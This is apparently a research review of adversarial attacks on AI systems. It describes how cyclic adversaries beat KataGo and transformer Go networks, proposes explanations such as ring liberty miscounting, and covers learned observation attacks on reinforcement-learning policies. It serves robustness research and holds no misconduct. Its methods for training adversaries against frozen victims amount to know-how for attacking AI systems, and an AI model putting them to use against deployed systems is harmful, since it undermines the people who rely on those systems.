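Wang and colleagues trained the adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It trained only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, because training on KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The adversary used KataGo's network design but started from random weights, so at first it lost almost every game. It could still learn from defeats, because KataGo's training method also teaches a network to predict details such as who will own each point. Wang and colleagues started it against an early, weak version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved it on to stronger versions and then to versions that searched more.

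The adversary also uses a tree search. At its own turns in the tree, the search explores the move *c* with the highest value of

V(*c*) + α · P(*c*) · √N / (1 + *n*(*c*)).

Here V(*c*) is the average estimated result of the lines already explored after *c*, and P(*c*) is the probability that the adversary's policy head gives to *c*. *n*(*c*) is the number of times the search has tried *c*, N is the total number of times it has tried any move in that position, and α is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have led to good results, and the second is larger for promising moves that the search has seldom tried.

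An ordinary Go program uses its own network to choose the opponent's moves in the search tree, as if the opponent played the way it does. The adversary's search instead runs KataGo's network on the position and samples the reply from KataGo's move probabilities, so it can find moves that would be bad against a good player but that KataGo answers wrongly. This method doesn't simulate KataGo's own search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that simulates it in full, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, and the simpler version was good enough for their main results.

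The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo to stop it passing early and trained a new adversary, which learned the cyclic attack. This training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own. The new adversary, with 600 visits per move, also beat KataGo without the patch.

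| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. But ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Given a billion visits to find a move that would save the game, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

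The adversary plays poorly against humans. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search was at a disadvantage in these games because it predicted KataGo's replies instead of a human's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since it does badly even against some other versions of KataGo. David Wu, KataGo's developer, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

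### Other programs with the same weakness

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, without retraining it, against two other programs that play above human level. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These win rates probably understate how vulnerable the two programs are, because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its opponent's.

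Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits per move, and won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, then the strongest program on the public server. He even beat that program after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

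The research team's web page *Vision transformer* adds Golaxy to the list of vulnerable programs and explains why the team suspected convolution. Each program might have its own flaw, but a common cause seemed more likely, and all of them had convolutional networks. (KataGo has since released transformer networks too, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*.) This evidence is only circumstantial. It can't show whether convolution is responsible, because KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also share AlphaZero's training method, in which a network learns from self-play guided by tree search.

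### How a network might miscount a ring

Wu proposed a mechanism in the online discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He compared a stack of three-by-three convolutions to a "game of telephone" between neighbouring points. The easiest way for the network to count a group's liberties is then to keep a running total, adding each stone's liberties to the total from the neighbour on one side and passing the result to the neighbour on the other.

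For simplicity, follow the totals in one direction only, and suppose that no empty point touches two stones of the group. If ℓ(*i*) is the number of liberties next to stone *i*, the total at that stone after *t* layers is

*c*ₜ(*i*) = ℓ(*i*) + *c*ₜ₋₁(*i* + 1), starting from *c*₀ = 0.

In a chain of 24 stones that has six liberties, the total at the first stone rises to six and stays there, because there are no stones beyond the last one to add more. If the ends are joined to make a ring, the total reaches six after 24 layers, but the network then counts the same liberties again, reaching 12 after 48 layers and 18 after 72. The ring still has only six liberties, so the network would greatly overestimate its safety.

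A correct method would record which points it had already counted. Wu notes that programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a network of connected points but forget to track which ones it has visited, so the code works on branching structures but fails on loops. Tracking visited points takes more of a neural network's capacity, and training does little to encourage this. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and a few layers can recognise them.

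Even when a large ring occurs, the wrong count may do no harm. In *Ars Technica article about go*, luigi quotes a forum post in which Wu points out that many rings really are alive. Stones around an empty point sometimes form a "false" eye, which fails because the opponent can capture some of those stones separately. In a ring, such stones may be connected through the rest of the ring, which makes the eye real. The network's wrong method then gives the right answer, so the result of the game does not correct the method.

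One participant in the online discussion doubted that Wu's theory fully explained the problem, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supported the theory, since KataGo fails consistently only when there is a large ring. The errors had disappeared when he edited many of the misjudged positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also badly misjudged rings when he tried test positions on them. He had noticed the problem in some of these programs a couple of years before anyone trained an adversary to exploit it.

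The edited positions are good evidence that the closed ring causes the error, but weaker evidence that the network passes liberty counts around it, because another faulty procedure could fail on the same shape. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation, that the error comes from convolution combined with too few examples. However, KataGo also misjudges some rings with a single stone missing, including the one in the game described above. A count that travels only through touching stones would stop at the gap, so the counting theory requires the network to treat stones that can easily be joined as already joined.

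### Reach and global pooling

Most Go networks have far more than the 18 three-by-three convolutional layers needed to connect opposite edges of the board. They can therefore combine information from the whole ring, and this theory does not imply otherwise.

According to *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021), AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, had 13 convolutional layers. With three-by-three windows, these layers could not connect the farthest points on the board. Later programs usually have 20 or 40 residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their input to their output. Even with one three-by-three convolution per block, 20 blocks span the board. The usual design has two per block, so 40 blocks have a reach of about 80 points.

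The cyclic attack also works on small boards. Wang and colleagues found that the adversary forms rings and wins on boards of 12 by 12 and larger. Only 11 steps separate opposite edges of a 12-by-12 board, and the KataGo network they attacked has 40 blocks. (The calculation gives an upper limit on reach. Training may make little use of signals from far away.)

On Wu's theory, more depth could make the problem worse, because liberty totals would have more layers in which to travel around a ring of stones. The network could learn to stop passing totals after a fixed number of layers, but no single number works for every group. If it passes totals in both directions, it starts to count some liberties twice after about 12 layers in a ring of 24 stones, but it needs 23 layers to pass information from one end of a 24-stone chain to the other.

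KataGo can also bypass this slow spread through "global pooling" layers, which Wu (2019) added because convolution alone has a limited reach, as described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. For each of a set of channels (the separate numbers that the network computes at every point), a pooling layer takes the average over the whole board, the same average scaled by the board's width, and the maximum. The network combines these figures and adds the result to other channels, equally at every point. The original network had such a layer in two or three of its blocks and in its two main outputs.

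Pooling carries information across the board in a single step, but it discards most detail about location. An average liberty count for the whole board does not show which liberties belong to a ring-shaped group or whether the network has counted them twice. ELF OpenGo, which came before Wu's pooling design, makes the same mistake on rings. Since the network can already combine information from across the board, the suspicion about convolution concerns the procedure it learns for judging groups.

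### KataGo's internal activations

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside KataGo by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. They completed or broke a ring of stones by moving one stone a single space or changing the colour of one or two stones. The best move and the safety of every group stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The team then ran the network on each position without search and compared the activations, the numbers each layer computes.

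In one pair from a real game, the activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out in a pair the team constructed by hand and, more faintly, in a pair where the ring was safe. They did not stand out in a control pair, where the ring was already broken and moving the stone did not affect it. They also differed between the original KataGo and a later version trained on positions with rings.

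These results show that part of the network responds specifically to rings, but not that it passes liberty counts around them. Wang and colleagues caution that the error may not begin at layer 26. The original network and the later version already differ markedly from about layer 21. The channels at layer 26 might also reflect an evaluation computed in earlier layers. A change that appears across the whole board at once looks more like the effect of global pooling than of a single three-by-three convolution, although the study did not test this. Researchers could test for a cause by altering those channels directly and checking whether KataGo then evaluates rings correctly.

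### Self-play as a rival explanation

The rival explanation is that KataGo misjudges rings because of the games it learned from. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that plays only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may stop exploring and settle on a faulty way of judging groups. If both sides overestimate the safety of a ring, neither is likely to attack it. The ring then survives, and training on that result reinforces the network's error.

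The adversary gives this view some support. It has KataGo's network design, including the convolutions, yet it learned to handle rings well enough to win almost every game. Its estimates of who was winning were also less confident than KataGo's and changed more gradually. So a convolutional network can learn something about rings from suitable games. But the adversary may have learned to judge only the kinds of ring that it builds, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it misjudges some of those too. In four of the ten adversary defeats they examined, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let KataGo save it.

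The two explanations are compatible. Wu's account requires both that the faulty procedure be easy for the network to learn and that it rarely lead to losses in training games. A participant in the online discussion described how the two could interact. If convolution prevents a network from learning a general rule about rings, a network that loses to rings in the top left corner might learn to avoid them only there. The adversary would then move to the top right, and training against each new attack would only shift the weakness around the board.

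Testing a Go program without convolutions would help to separate the explanations. A transformer trained by the same kind of self-play should judge large rings correctly if convolution is the main cause, and an adversary would have to find some other weakness. If self-play is the main cause, the transformer should misjudge them too, because its training games would contain just as few rings in danger.

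Under Wu's combined account, a transformer might or might not share the weakness. Attention lets distant stones exchange information in a single layer, but the network still has to learn which stones are connected, and a shortcut that works in more than 99.9% of games might again be the easiest to learn. If a transformer had the same weakness, convolution could not be necessary for it, though convolution might still make it more likely. Wu said he had no idea what the result would be, and nobody he knew had tried a transformer in Go. Tseng and colleagues later trained one.

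## Do transformers protect a Go program?

A Go program built on a transformer can have the same weakness as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues trained one entirely on its own games, and an adversary they retrained against it won 78% of games with a cyclic attack. A network that mixes convolution with attention has lost far fewer games to the original adversary than a purely convolutional network did, but nobody appears to have retrained the adversary against it. KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. They seem to play better than its convolutional networks, but there appears to be no published test of how they handle the ring-shaped groups that cyclic attacks exploit.

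### A transformer that learned from its own games

Tseng and colleagues replaced only the backbone of KataGo's network, the layers between the input and the outputs. The input describes each point of the board with 22 yes-or-no features, such as the colour of any stone there. It also describes the whole game with 19 numbers, which encode information such as the rules in force and which of the last five moves were passes. The team copied those 19 numbers to every point, padded the board from 19 by 19 to 20 by 20, and divided it into 100 patches of two by two points. The transformer therefore scores about 10,000 pairs of patches in each layer, compared with 130,321 pairs if every point had its own token.

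The final network has 16 layers and 29.2 million parameters, compared with 46.6 million parameters in the KataGo network that lost to the original cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues chose the patch size and width by trying 21 combinations of settings on recorded KataGo games and keeping those that learned fastest. They set the depth separately, by doubling an eight-layer design that had done well.

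Training began with a four-layer transformer, moved to eight layers and ended with 16. Each larger network first learned from the smaller one's games and then played its own. The training used no games played by convolutional networks. If the transformer had learned from KataGo's games, it could have picked up KataGo's misjudgement of rings from the recorded results, and the experiment would have been weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

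Tseng and colleagues used about 1,247 GPU-days for training, where a GPU-day is one day of computation on one Nvidia V100 chip. They estimate that training would have taken 563 GPU-days with a faster number format, but they discovered late that they had been using a slower one. Both figures are small compared with the 21,681 GPU-days used to train the KataGo network.

### How well the transformer plays

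Go players often measure strength on the Elo scale, on which a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 300 points to 85%. By playing the transformer against several KataGo networks, Tseng and colleagues estimated its rating at 3,863 when it used 32,768 visits per move. The highest rating any human had reached on the same scale was 3,877. With 65,536 visits the estimate rose to 3,974, a little above the best human.

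Games against people fit this estimate. The transformer played 1,000 ranked games on a public Go server and reached as high as ninth place, among other programs. Most of its opponents were human, and it usually gave them a handicap of one to six stones. It also won two of three games against professionals.

But the transformer needs a lot of search to play this well. A KataGo network from late 2023, which had about 60 times as much training, reached a similar level with only 64 visits per move. The transformer's design was probably not the main limit on its strength. Tseng and colleagues trained another 16-layer transformer on games by KataGo's stronger networks, and it was about 277 Elo points stronger than the one trained on its own games.

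### The original adversary and the retrained one

The original cyclic adversary, which had trained against a convolutional KataGo network, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits per move. It had won similarly few games against two other convolutional programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. The adversary plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs beat it, so even a few wins suggest that the transformer makes the same mistake as KataGo. However, another adversary in the study, which exploited a different mistake in the late-2023 KataGo network, won no games against the transformer, even when the transformer used only four visits per move.

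The transformer lost one game in 40 to the original adversary, and an evaluator who tested nothing else might have called it robust. Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary, starting from its existing weights, against a frozen copy of the transformer that used one visit per move. Each time the adversary reached a set win rate, they doubled the transformer's visits, up to 2,048. They raised the required win rate from 75% to 90% once the transformer used 256 visits, because games against a deeper search take more compute to generate.

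At 1,024 visits, the researchers noticed that the adversary's win rate was about 14 percentage points higher in training than in separate tests. They changed the transformer's settings in training to resemble those in the tests, which lowered the adversary's win rate. They then returned to 256 visits and gradually increased the number again.

The retrained adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times as much search as it had faced in training. The adversary's network is a small convolutional network with about a million parameters. It still builds rings, but it tends to put small groups inside them and leave little open space on the board. It also moves the ring towards the centre and forms another boundary of stones around it.

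The transformer fails all three of the study's tests of robustness. Like KataGo, it lacks human robustness because it makes a mistake that an amateur could avoid. It fails the inference-compute test because extra search helps it less against the adversary than against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. It also fails the training-compute test, which depends on how much compute the attack requires.

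Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had beaten KataGo with a cyclic attack, also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits per move without a computer's help. He copied the kind of inner group that had worked for the original adversary and gave the stones surrounding the ring plenty of liberties. The transformer could not escape by capturing those stones once the threat was close, so it had to detect the danger many moves ahead. This attack was the easiest to carry out of those in the study that he tried to reproduce.

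### What the attack cost

In total, training the adversary took 2,632 GPU-days, or 467% of the 563 that Tseng and colleagues count for the transformer. On this measure, the attack looks far more expensive than the system it defeated. But 2,223 of those GPU-days went into teaching the original adversary to beat KataGo. Retraining it against the transformer took only 409, or 73% of the transformer's own training. (The 409 is again an estimate for the faster number format. The team actually spent 711 GPU-days on retraining, which is 57% of the 1,247 that it spent on the transformer.)

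An attacker who already has the original adversary needs compute only for the retraining. One who starts from scratch might need compute for both stages, but might also find a method that takes less compute than learning to beat KataGo first. The 467% is therefore only an upper limit on the transformer's training-compute robustness, and possibly a very loose one.

The percentages are high partly because the transformer took little compute to train. The original adversary's 2,223 GPU-days are about four times the transformer's training compute but only 10% of KataGo's, by Tseng and colleagues' revised estimate. The 409 GPU-days of retraining are 73% of the transformer's training compute but would be only 1.9% of KataGo's. If the team had trained the transformer for ten times as long and the attack had needed the same compute, retraining would have taken about 7% of the transformer's training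 compute. Nobody knows whether the attack would have needed the same compute. The figures therefore don't show that a transformer is harder to attack than a convolutional network.

### What remains of the case against convolution

The transformer was trained without any games from a convolutional network and still misjudges rings, so convolution isn't necessary for the mistake. Tseng and colleagues go further and conclude that convolutional architectures don't cause it. They suspect either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general. But convolution could still make the mistake more likely or harder to unlearn, and one transformer with the same weakness doesn't rule this out.

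Tseng and colleagues trained a convolutional network for comparison. It had ten blocks and about 3 million parameters, and took 121 GPU-days to train. It learned faster than the four-layer transformer and ended up about as strong as the eight-layer one, which has five times as many parameters. But it was weaker than the 16-layer transformer that was the adversary's main victim, so the study lacks a closely matched convolutional network, which would help to settle the question.

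The adversary retrained against the transformer was also highly effective against this convolutional network, so it must have been exploiting a mistake that the two architectures share rather than a peculiarity of attention.

Both networks became more vulnerable as they grew stronger. The convolutional network started losing to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that transformers may be marginally more robust at a given strength. This advantage is doubtful because the comparison favoured the transformer. The original adversary had learned its attack on a convolutional network and was used unchanged. It would have been fairer to train a new adversary against each network, but the team didn't train one against the convolutional network.

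Sixteen layers seem to be enough for the network to work out which stones are connected, though training may never find a correct method. Even with attention, the network would have to do this in stages. In principle, each layer could combine the information stored for a stone about its part of a chain with the information stored for the other stones in that part, doubling the length covered. Five layers would then cover a ring of 24 stones.

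To test whether the transformer's lack of depth was the problem, Tseng and colleagues used smaller boards, where a shallow network should process the whole position more easily and so do better. The retrained adversary still beat the transformer on boards as small as 13 by 13. The original adversary had needed boards of at least 12 by 12 to beat KataGo, so the transformer hardly improves on KataGo in this respect.

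The team also built a position by hand on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but over ten trials with 512 visits the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When the team changed one stone to break the ring, the transformer's estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly too. Given these results, a few more layers are unlikely to help, although Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might judge rings correctly.

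One of the professional games also hints that the training procedure matters more than the architecture. The transformer lost to Ryan Li after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence in one corner. Early versions of KataGo had misplayed it too, until the developer manually added positions from the sequence to the training. Tseng and colleagues didn't have those positions. When Li agreed to avoid the sequence in the next game, the transformer won. The transformer was trained in much the same way as KataGo, and it seems to have developed a second weakness that KataGo once had, despite its different architecture. This is only one game, though, and any learner may have trouble with difficult openings.

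The study's biggest gap is that it trained only one 16-layer transformer by self-play, on a modest budget. A second run might have produced a network that was easier or harder to attack. But a single counterexample is enough to refute the idea that removing convolution makes a Go program safe.

### A network that alternates convolution and attention

A single network can also combine convolution with transformers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ResTNet, a family of networks that combine residual blocks (R), each with two convolutional layers, and transformer blocks (T). (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) Unlike Tseng and colleagues' transformer, ResTNet has one token for each point on the board, and each token keeps its position as the network switches between convolution and attention.

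To find a good arrangement, Ju and colleagues first trained six-block networks on a 9-by-9 board. Each network learned from a million games of self-play, then played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks with two seconds per move. Because thinking time was equal, a slower network could examine fewer positions.

| Order of blocks | Time to evaluate a position | Games won against KataGo |
|---|---|---|
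| RRRRRR | 3.07 ms | 54.60% |
| RRTRRT | 4.57 ms | 60.80% |
| RTRRRT | 4.57 ms | 54.35% |
| RRRRTT | 4.24 ms | 51.75% |
| RRRTRT | 4.57 ms | 49.10% |
| TRRRRT | 4.57 ms | 43.90% |
| TTTTTT | 8.13 ms | 39.85% |

More attention layers did not make a stronger player. The pure transformer did poorly, and a network with one residual block followed by five transformer blocks did worse still, winning 31.15% of its games. Ju and colleagues attribute this to a lack of convolutional layers to pick out local patterns. The order of the blocks also mattered, with win rates differing by up to 17 percentage points among five networks in the table that each have four residual blocks and two transformer blocks. Chance in the test games accounts for only about two points either way, but Ju and colleagues report a single result for each arrangement, so part of the spread may come from random variation in training.

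The best pattern, RRT, also did better than convolution alone on the full board. Ju and colleagues compared a convolutional network of ten residual blocks with a hybrid that starts with one residual block and then repeats RRT three times. The hybrid won 60.90% of 2,000 games against small KataGo networks at five seconds per move, and the convolutional network won 53.60%. In a similar comparison in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, the win rates were 58.0% for the hybrid and 50.4% for the convolutional network.

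The two full-board Go networks learned from a million games between highly ranked human players, because self-play would have taken more computation. This makes the comparison cleaner in one respect, since both networks trained on the same games for the same number of steps.

### ResTNet against the cyclic adversary

Ju and colleagues took 24 games in which the original adversary had made KataGo form a ring. In one test, they asked each network to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 (certainly White) to 1 (certainly Black). The squared error is 0 for a fully confident correct answer and 4 for a fully confident wrong one. A network that answers 0 everywhere, and so makes no prediction, has an error of 1.

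The convolutional network's average error was 2.58, much worse than making no prediction, while the hybrid's was 1.07. The hybrid did better than the convolutional network in 20 of the 24 games, but in 11 of them its error was still above 1, and in one it reached 3.19. The hybrid is confidently wrong about rings much less often than the convolutional network, but it still gets many of them wrong.

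In the other test, the networks played games from the 24 positions. Each position already had a ring on the board, and the network had to find the moves that would save it. Because the adversary's play varies at random, each network played 30 games from every position, or 720 in all. The adversary won 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid.

The hybrid lost less often from each of the 24 positions, so a few favourable ones can't explain the result. The size of the improvement varied a lot. The adversary's win rate fell from 90% to 3.33% in one position, but only from 20% to 16.67% in another. Across the 24 positions, its win rate against the hybrid ranged from 0% to 50%.

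The hybrid is also the stronger player overall, which might explain some of its advantage. But strength alone probably doesn't explain the advantage, since Tseng and colleagues found that their networks became more vulnerable to cyclic attacks as they improved. Ju and colleagues also don't state how much search the networks used in these games, which is a more serious gap. A network that searches more can find a saving move even when it misjudges the ring at first, so the 23.91% figure could have been much higher or lower with a different search budget.

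These results also cast doubt on self-play as the sole cause of the weakness. The purely convolutional network learned only from human games, yet it misjudged rings badly. Tseng and colleagues' transformer, which has no convolutional backbone and learned only from self-play, misjudged them too. A shortage of endangered rings in the training games would explain both results. Human players presumably produce such rings about as rarely as programs do, so neither network would have had many examples to learn from. Architecture could then affect how readily a network learns from those few examples. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because Ju and colleagues chose positions that KataGo had already misjudged, and their convolutional network might lose some of them because it plays worse in general.

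### Ladders

Ju and colleagues also tested the networks on ladders, another pattern that can stretch across the whole board. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones in a zigzag, threatening to capture it with every move. The group escapes if the zigzag runs into a friendly stone, which may be on the far side of the board. Beginners learn to follow the zigzag in their heads, but AlphaZero-style networks have long had trouble with it.

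Ju and colleagues tested whether each network's internal activations contain information about whether a group caught in a ladder will escape. They froze the trained network, added a new output, and trained only that output to predict the result on about 1.66 million ladders. They then tested it on another 166,500. Escapes and captures were equally common, and an undecided answer counted as wrong. Accuracy was 59.15% with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the hybrid.

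The result supports the idea that attention helps a network combine distant information. It is only indirect evidence about robustness, because no known adversary wins by luring programs into ladders. Finding the answer to a ladder inside the network also doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose moves. KataGo doesn't rely on its layers alone to read ladders, since its input already marks points that may be involved in one.

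A few attention maps support the same conclusion. In one position, an attention head gave most of its weight to white stones that would survive to the end of the game, although they were scattered across the board. Ju and colleagues chose these maps as illustrations and didn't test whether blocking that attention changes the network's play.

### Why the two studies do not conflict

The ResTNet result concerns a fixed attack. Adding attention helped a network handle particular rings that an existing adversary had built against KataGo. But Tseng and colleagues found that a pure transformer loses when the adversary can adapt. A ResTNet could easily turn out to handle the fixed attack better and still lose to an adaptive one.

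The 23.91% result against the hybrid and the original adversary's 2.5% win rate against the pure transformer don't show that removing convolution entirely is safer, because the games started from different positions. The pure transformer started from an empty board, so the adversary first had to lure it into forming a ring, while the hybrid started with the ring in place. The networks also differ in their training and search.

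After retraining, an adversary that had won one game in 40 against the pure transformer won more than three in four, even though the transformer searched 128 times as many positions in the later test. This is a good reason to doubt that the original adversary's win rate against ResTNet from these 24 positions would stay at 23.91% after retraining. KataGo networks trained on ring positions also resisted the original adversary but lost to retrained versions of it. An attacker could first train the adversary from the 24 positions, where it already wins some games against ResTNet, and then train it to reach similar positions from an empty board.

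A retrained adversary may still do worse against the hybrid than against the convolutional network. If the hybrid judges more kinds of ring correctly, the adversary may need longer to find one that works, or may find only attacks that fail against deeper search. Ju and colleagues leave other adversarial strategies to future research. They also expect self-play to reduce the hybrid's losses further, but the pure transformer's record gives little support for this, because self-play did not teach that network to judge rings.

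### KataGo's transformer networks of 2026

In 2024, the evidence suggested that using a transformer to defend a Go program would make it play worse. Tseng and colleagues' transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and played worse with the same computation per move. Ju and colleagues' pure transformer was also weaker when given the same thinking time.

The evidence from chess was more mixed. Tseng and colleagues cite Czech, Blüml and Kersting (2023), who found convolutional networks stronger than both a vision transformer and a hybrid for the same amount of computation. But Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, had used transformers since 2022, and a transformer version won a major computer chess cup in 2023. Matovic, in *Lc0 Blog Post*, quotes the developers' February 2024 announcement that their best transformer was nearly 300 Elo points stronger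 than their best convolutional network in "raw policy", where each network plays the move its policy head rates highest, without search. By the Elo formula, the transformer should score about 85%. This comparison doesn't account for speed, and a slower network loses some of its lead when both programs search for a fixed time.

KataGo's new networks make the 2024 findings on strength in Go out of date. Its release notes reportedly describe transformers as generally much stronger than the existing design for the same amount of computation. AI Sensei, a commercial service that analyses games with KataGo, switched its servers to the strongest transformer and kept the amount of search per position the same. It reports significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. AI Sensei is promoting its own product and gives no figures, but its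 account agrees with the release notes.

The earlier transformer's short training may partly explain this reversal, since the same design played much better after learning from stronger games. It was also run inefficiently, because Tseng and colleagues used a general-purpose system instead of KataGo's specialised code. Two of KataGo's own convolutional networks ran 28% and 43% slower on that system.

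A Go program therefore no longer has to give up playing strength to use a transformer, but it is unclear whether the transformer makes it more robust. Misreading complicated fights less often might also mean misjudging rings less often, but AI Sensei doesn't mention rings. There appears to be no published test of the new networks on cyclic positions or against a retrained adversary.

The lack of a known attack is not evidence that the networks are safe. Attacking a new KataGo network takes programming as well as computation, because the adversary's search has to run the victim's network each time it simulates the victim's reply. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack the larger convolutional networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, partly because their modified version of the program needed further work to run them.

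If someone tests the new transformers and finds that they handle rings well, the reason may be their training data rather than their architecture. Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its self-play games from ring positions, and the transformers may have learned from those games. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same games, train a second pair without the games that start from ring positions, and then retrain an adversary against all four. KataGo's public training data should make this feasible, since an outside contributor used mostly those data to train a strong convolutional network that KataGo released in March 2026.

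## How do network size, memory and attention affect attacks on observations?

An attacker who can alter what the victim observes has an easier task than an attacker in Go, who has to lure the victim into a position it misjudges. Altered observations can make the victim fail even when the true situation is ordinary. Huang and colleagues showed in 2017 that small changes to the screen could make Atari policies fail, but all their policies had the same network design, so the experiments can't show how architecture affects robustness.

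Later researchers who varied the network found more harmful inputs in larger networks and higher rewards under attack in networks with memory, but little benefit from an attention module alone. The evidence on memory is the most useful, because the researchers who tested it trained new attackers against every policy. In those tests, adversarial training helped more than memory did.

### The attacker's problem over a whole episode

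An attacker fools a classifier by causing one wrong answer. A policy makes hundreds of decisions in an episode, and its attacker wants to lower the total reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, describe the attacker as a function ν that replaces each true state *s*ₜ with a false one, *ŝ*ₜ = ν(*s*ₜ). The attacker looks for the function that solves

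minimise over ν the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ *r*ₜ subject to ‖*ŝ*ₜ − *s*ₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step *t*.

Here *r*ₜ is the victim's reward at step *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The victim chooses its action from π(·|*ŝ*ₜ), but the consequences depend on the true state.

An attack can change the victim's action without lowering its score. The attacker can also accept less damage now to do more later. Suppose that one false observation would make the victim lose 1 point immediately, and another would lose it no points but send it into a corridor where the next false observation makes it lose 10. An attack planned one step at a time uses the first, while an attack planned over the episode uses the second.

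If the victim is fixed and reacts only to its current observation, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, just as an adversarial policy does. The attacker's actions are the false observations, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The attacker doesn't need the victim's gradients, so gradient masking doesn't protect the victim.

An attacker can do much more damage by planning ahead. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary policy for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Without interference, the policy averaged a reward of 5,687. Random noise reduced this to 5,261, and an attack that changed the robot's action as much as possible at each step reduced it to 1,759. A learned attack that planned ahead reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk in the wrong direction.

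They also showed that a policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. In a small grid world, they stored the best action for each cell in a table and let the attacker shift the agent's observed position by one cell. The agent reached its goal when it saw its true position, but under attack it repeatedly walked into a trap. So some of a policy's weakness may come from errors in the network, and some from relying on a single observation that may be false. A less sensitive network addresses the network errors, and memory might reduce the reliance on a single observation.

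### Network size

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured how common harmful inputs are for networks of different sizes. They used formal verification, which proves statements about a network's output for whole ranges of inputs. Their tool takes a range for each input, such as 0 to 1 for every sensor reading, and calculates layer by layer which outputs could result. If the result is too imprecise to show whether the policy obeys a safety rule, the tool splits the range and repeats the calculation on each piece. The "adversarial rate" is the percentage of the input space in which the policy breaks the rule.

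Corsi and colleagues tested 25 policies in Jumping World, the simpler of their two tasks, in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. The agent must not move towards an obstacle that its sensors report in the next cell. Each policy took about 120,000 actions, and none had a collision. But verification found inputs that made policies from all five random seeds break the rule, and agents that started near those inputs collided about 1% to 2% of the time.

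The second task was robot navigation using distance sensors. For each network size, Corsi and colleagues averaged the adversarial rates of the four best-performing policies.

| Hidden layers × units per layer | Jumping World | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 0.09% ± 0.04 | 1.69% ± 1.35 |
| 4 × 128 | 0.12% ± 0.01 | 2.14% ± 1.03 |
| 4 × 256 | 0.17% ± 0.03 | 2.52% ± 1.58 |
| 6 × 256 | 0.20% ± 0.03 | 4.59% ± 0.73 |

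The rate rises with size in both tasks. In navigation, though, the three smallest sizes differ less from each other than policies of the same size do, and only the largest network has a clearly higher rate. The comparison isolates size fairly well, because the policies were trained the same way and Corsi and colleagues kept only those that performed well. Verification also covers the whole input space, so unlike a fixed attack, it can't make a network look more robust just because the network is unfamiliar to the attacker.

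But the adversarial rate doesn't measure how much reward an attacker can take away. An attacker needs only one harmful input within reach at the right moment. A network with a few harmful inputs spread across the input space could be easier to attack than one with many harmful inputs in a region it seldom visits. This matters because the larger networks' harmful inputs also seemed more concentrated. The networks were also tiny by current standards. The largest had roughly 330,000 weights, less than a hundredth as many as the KataGo network that lost to the cyclic adversary.

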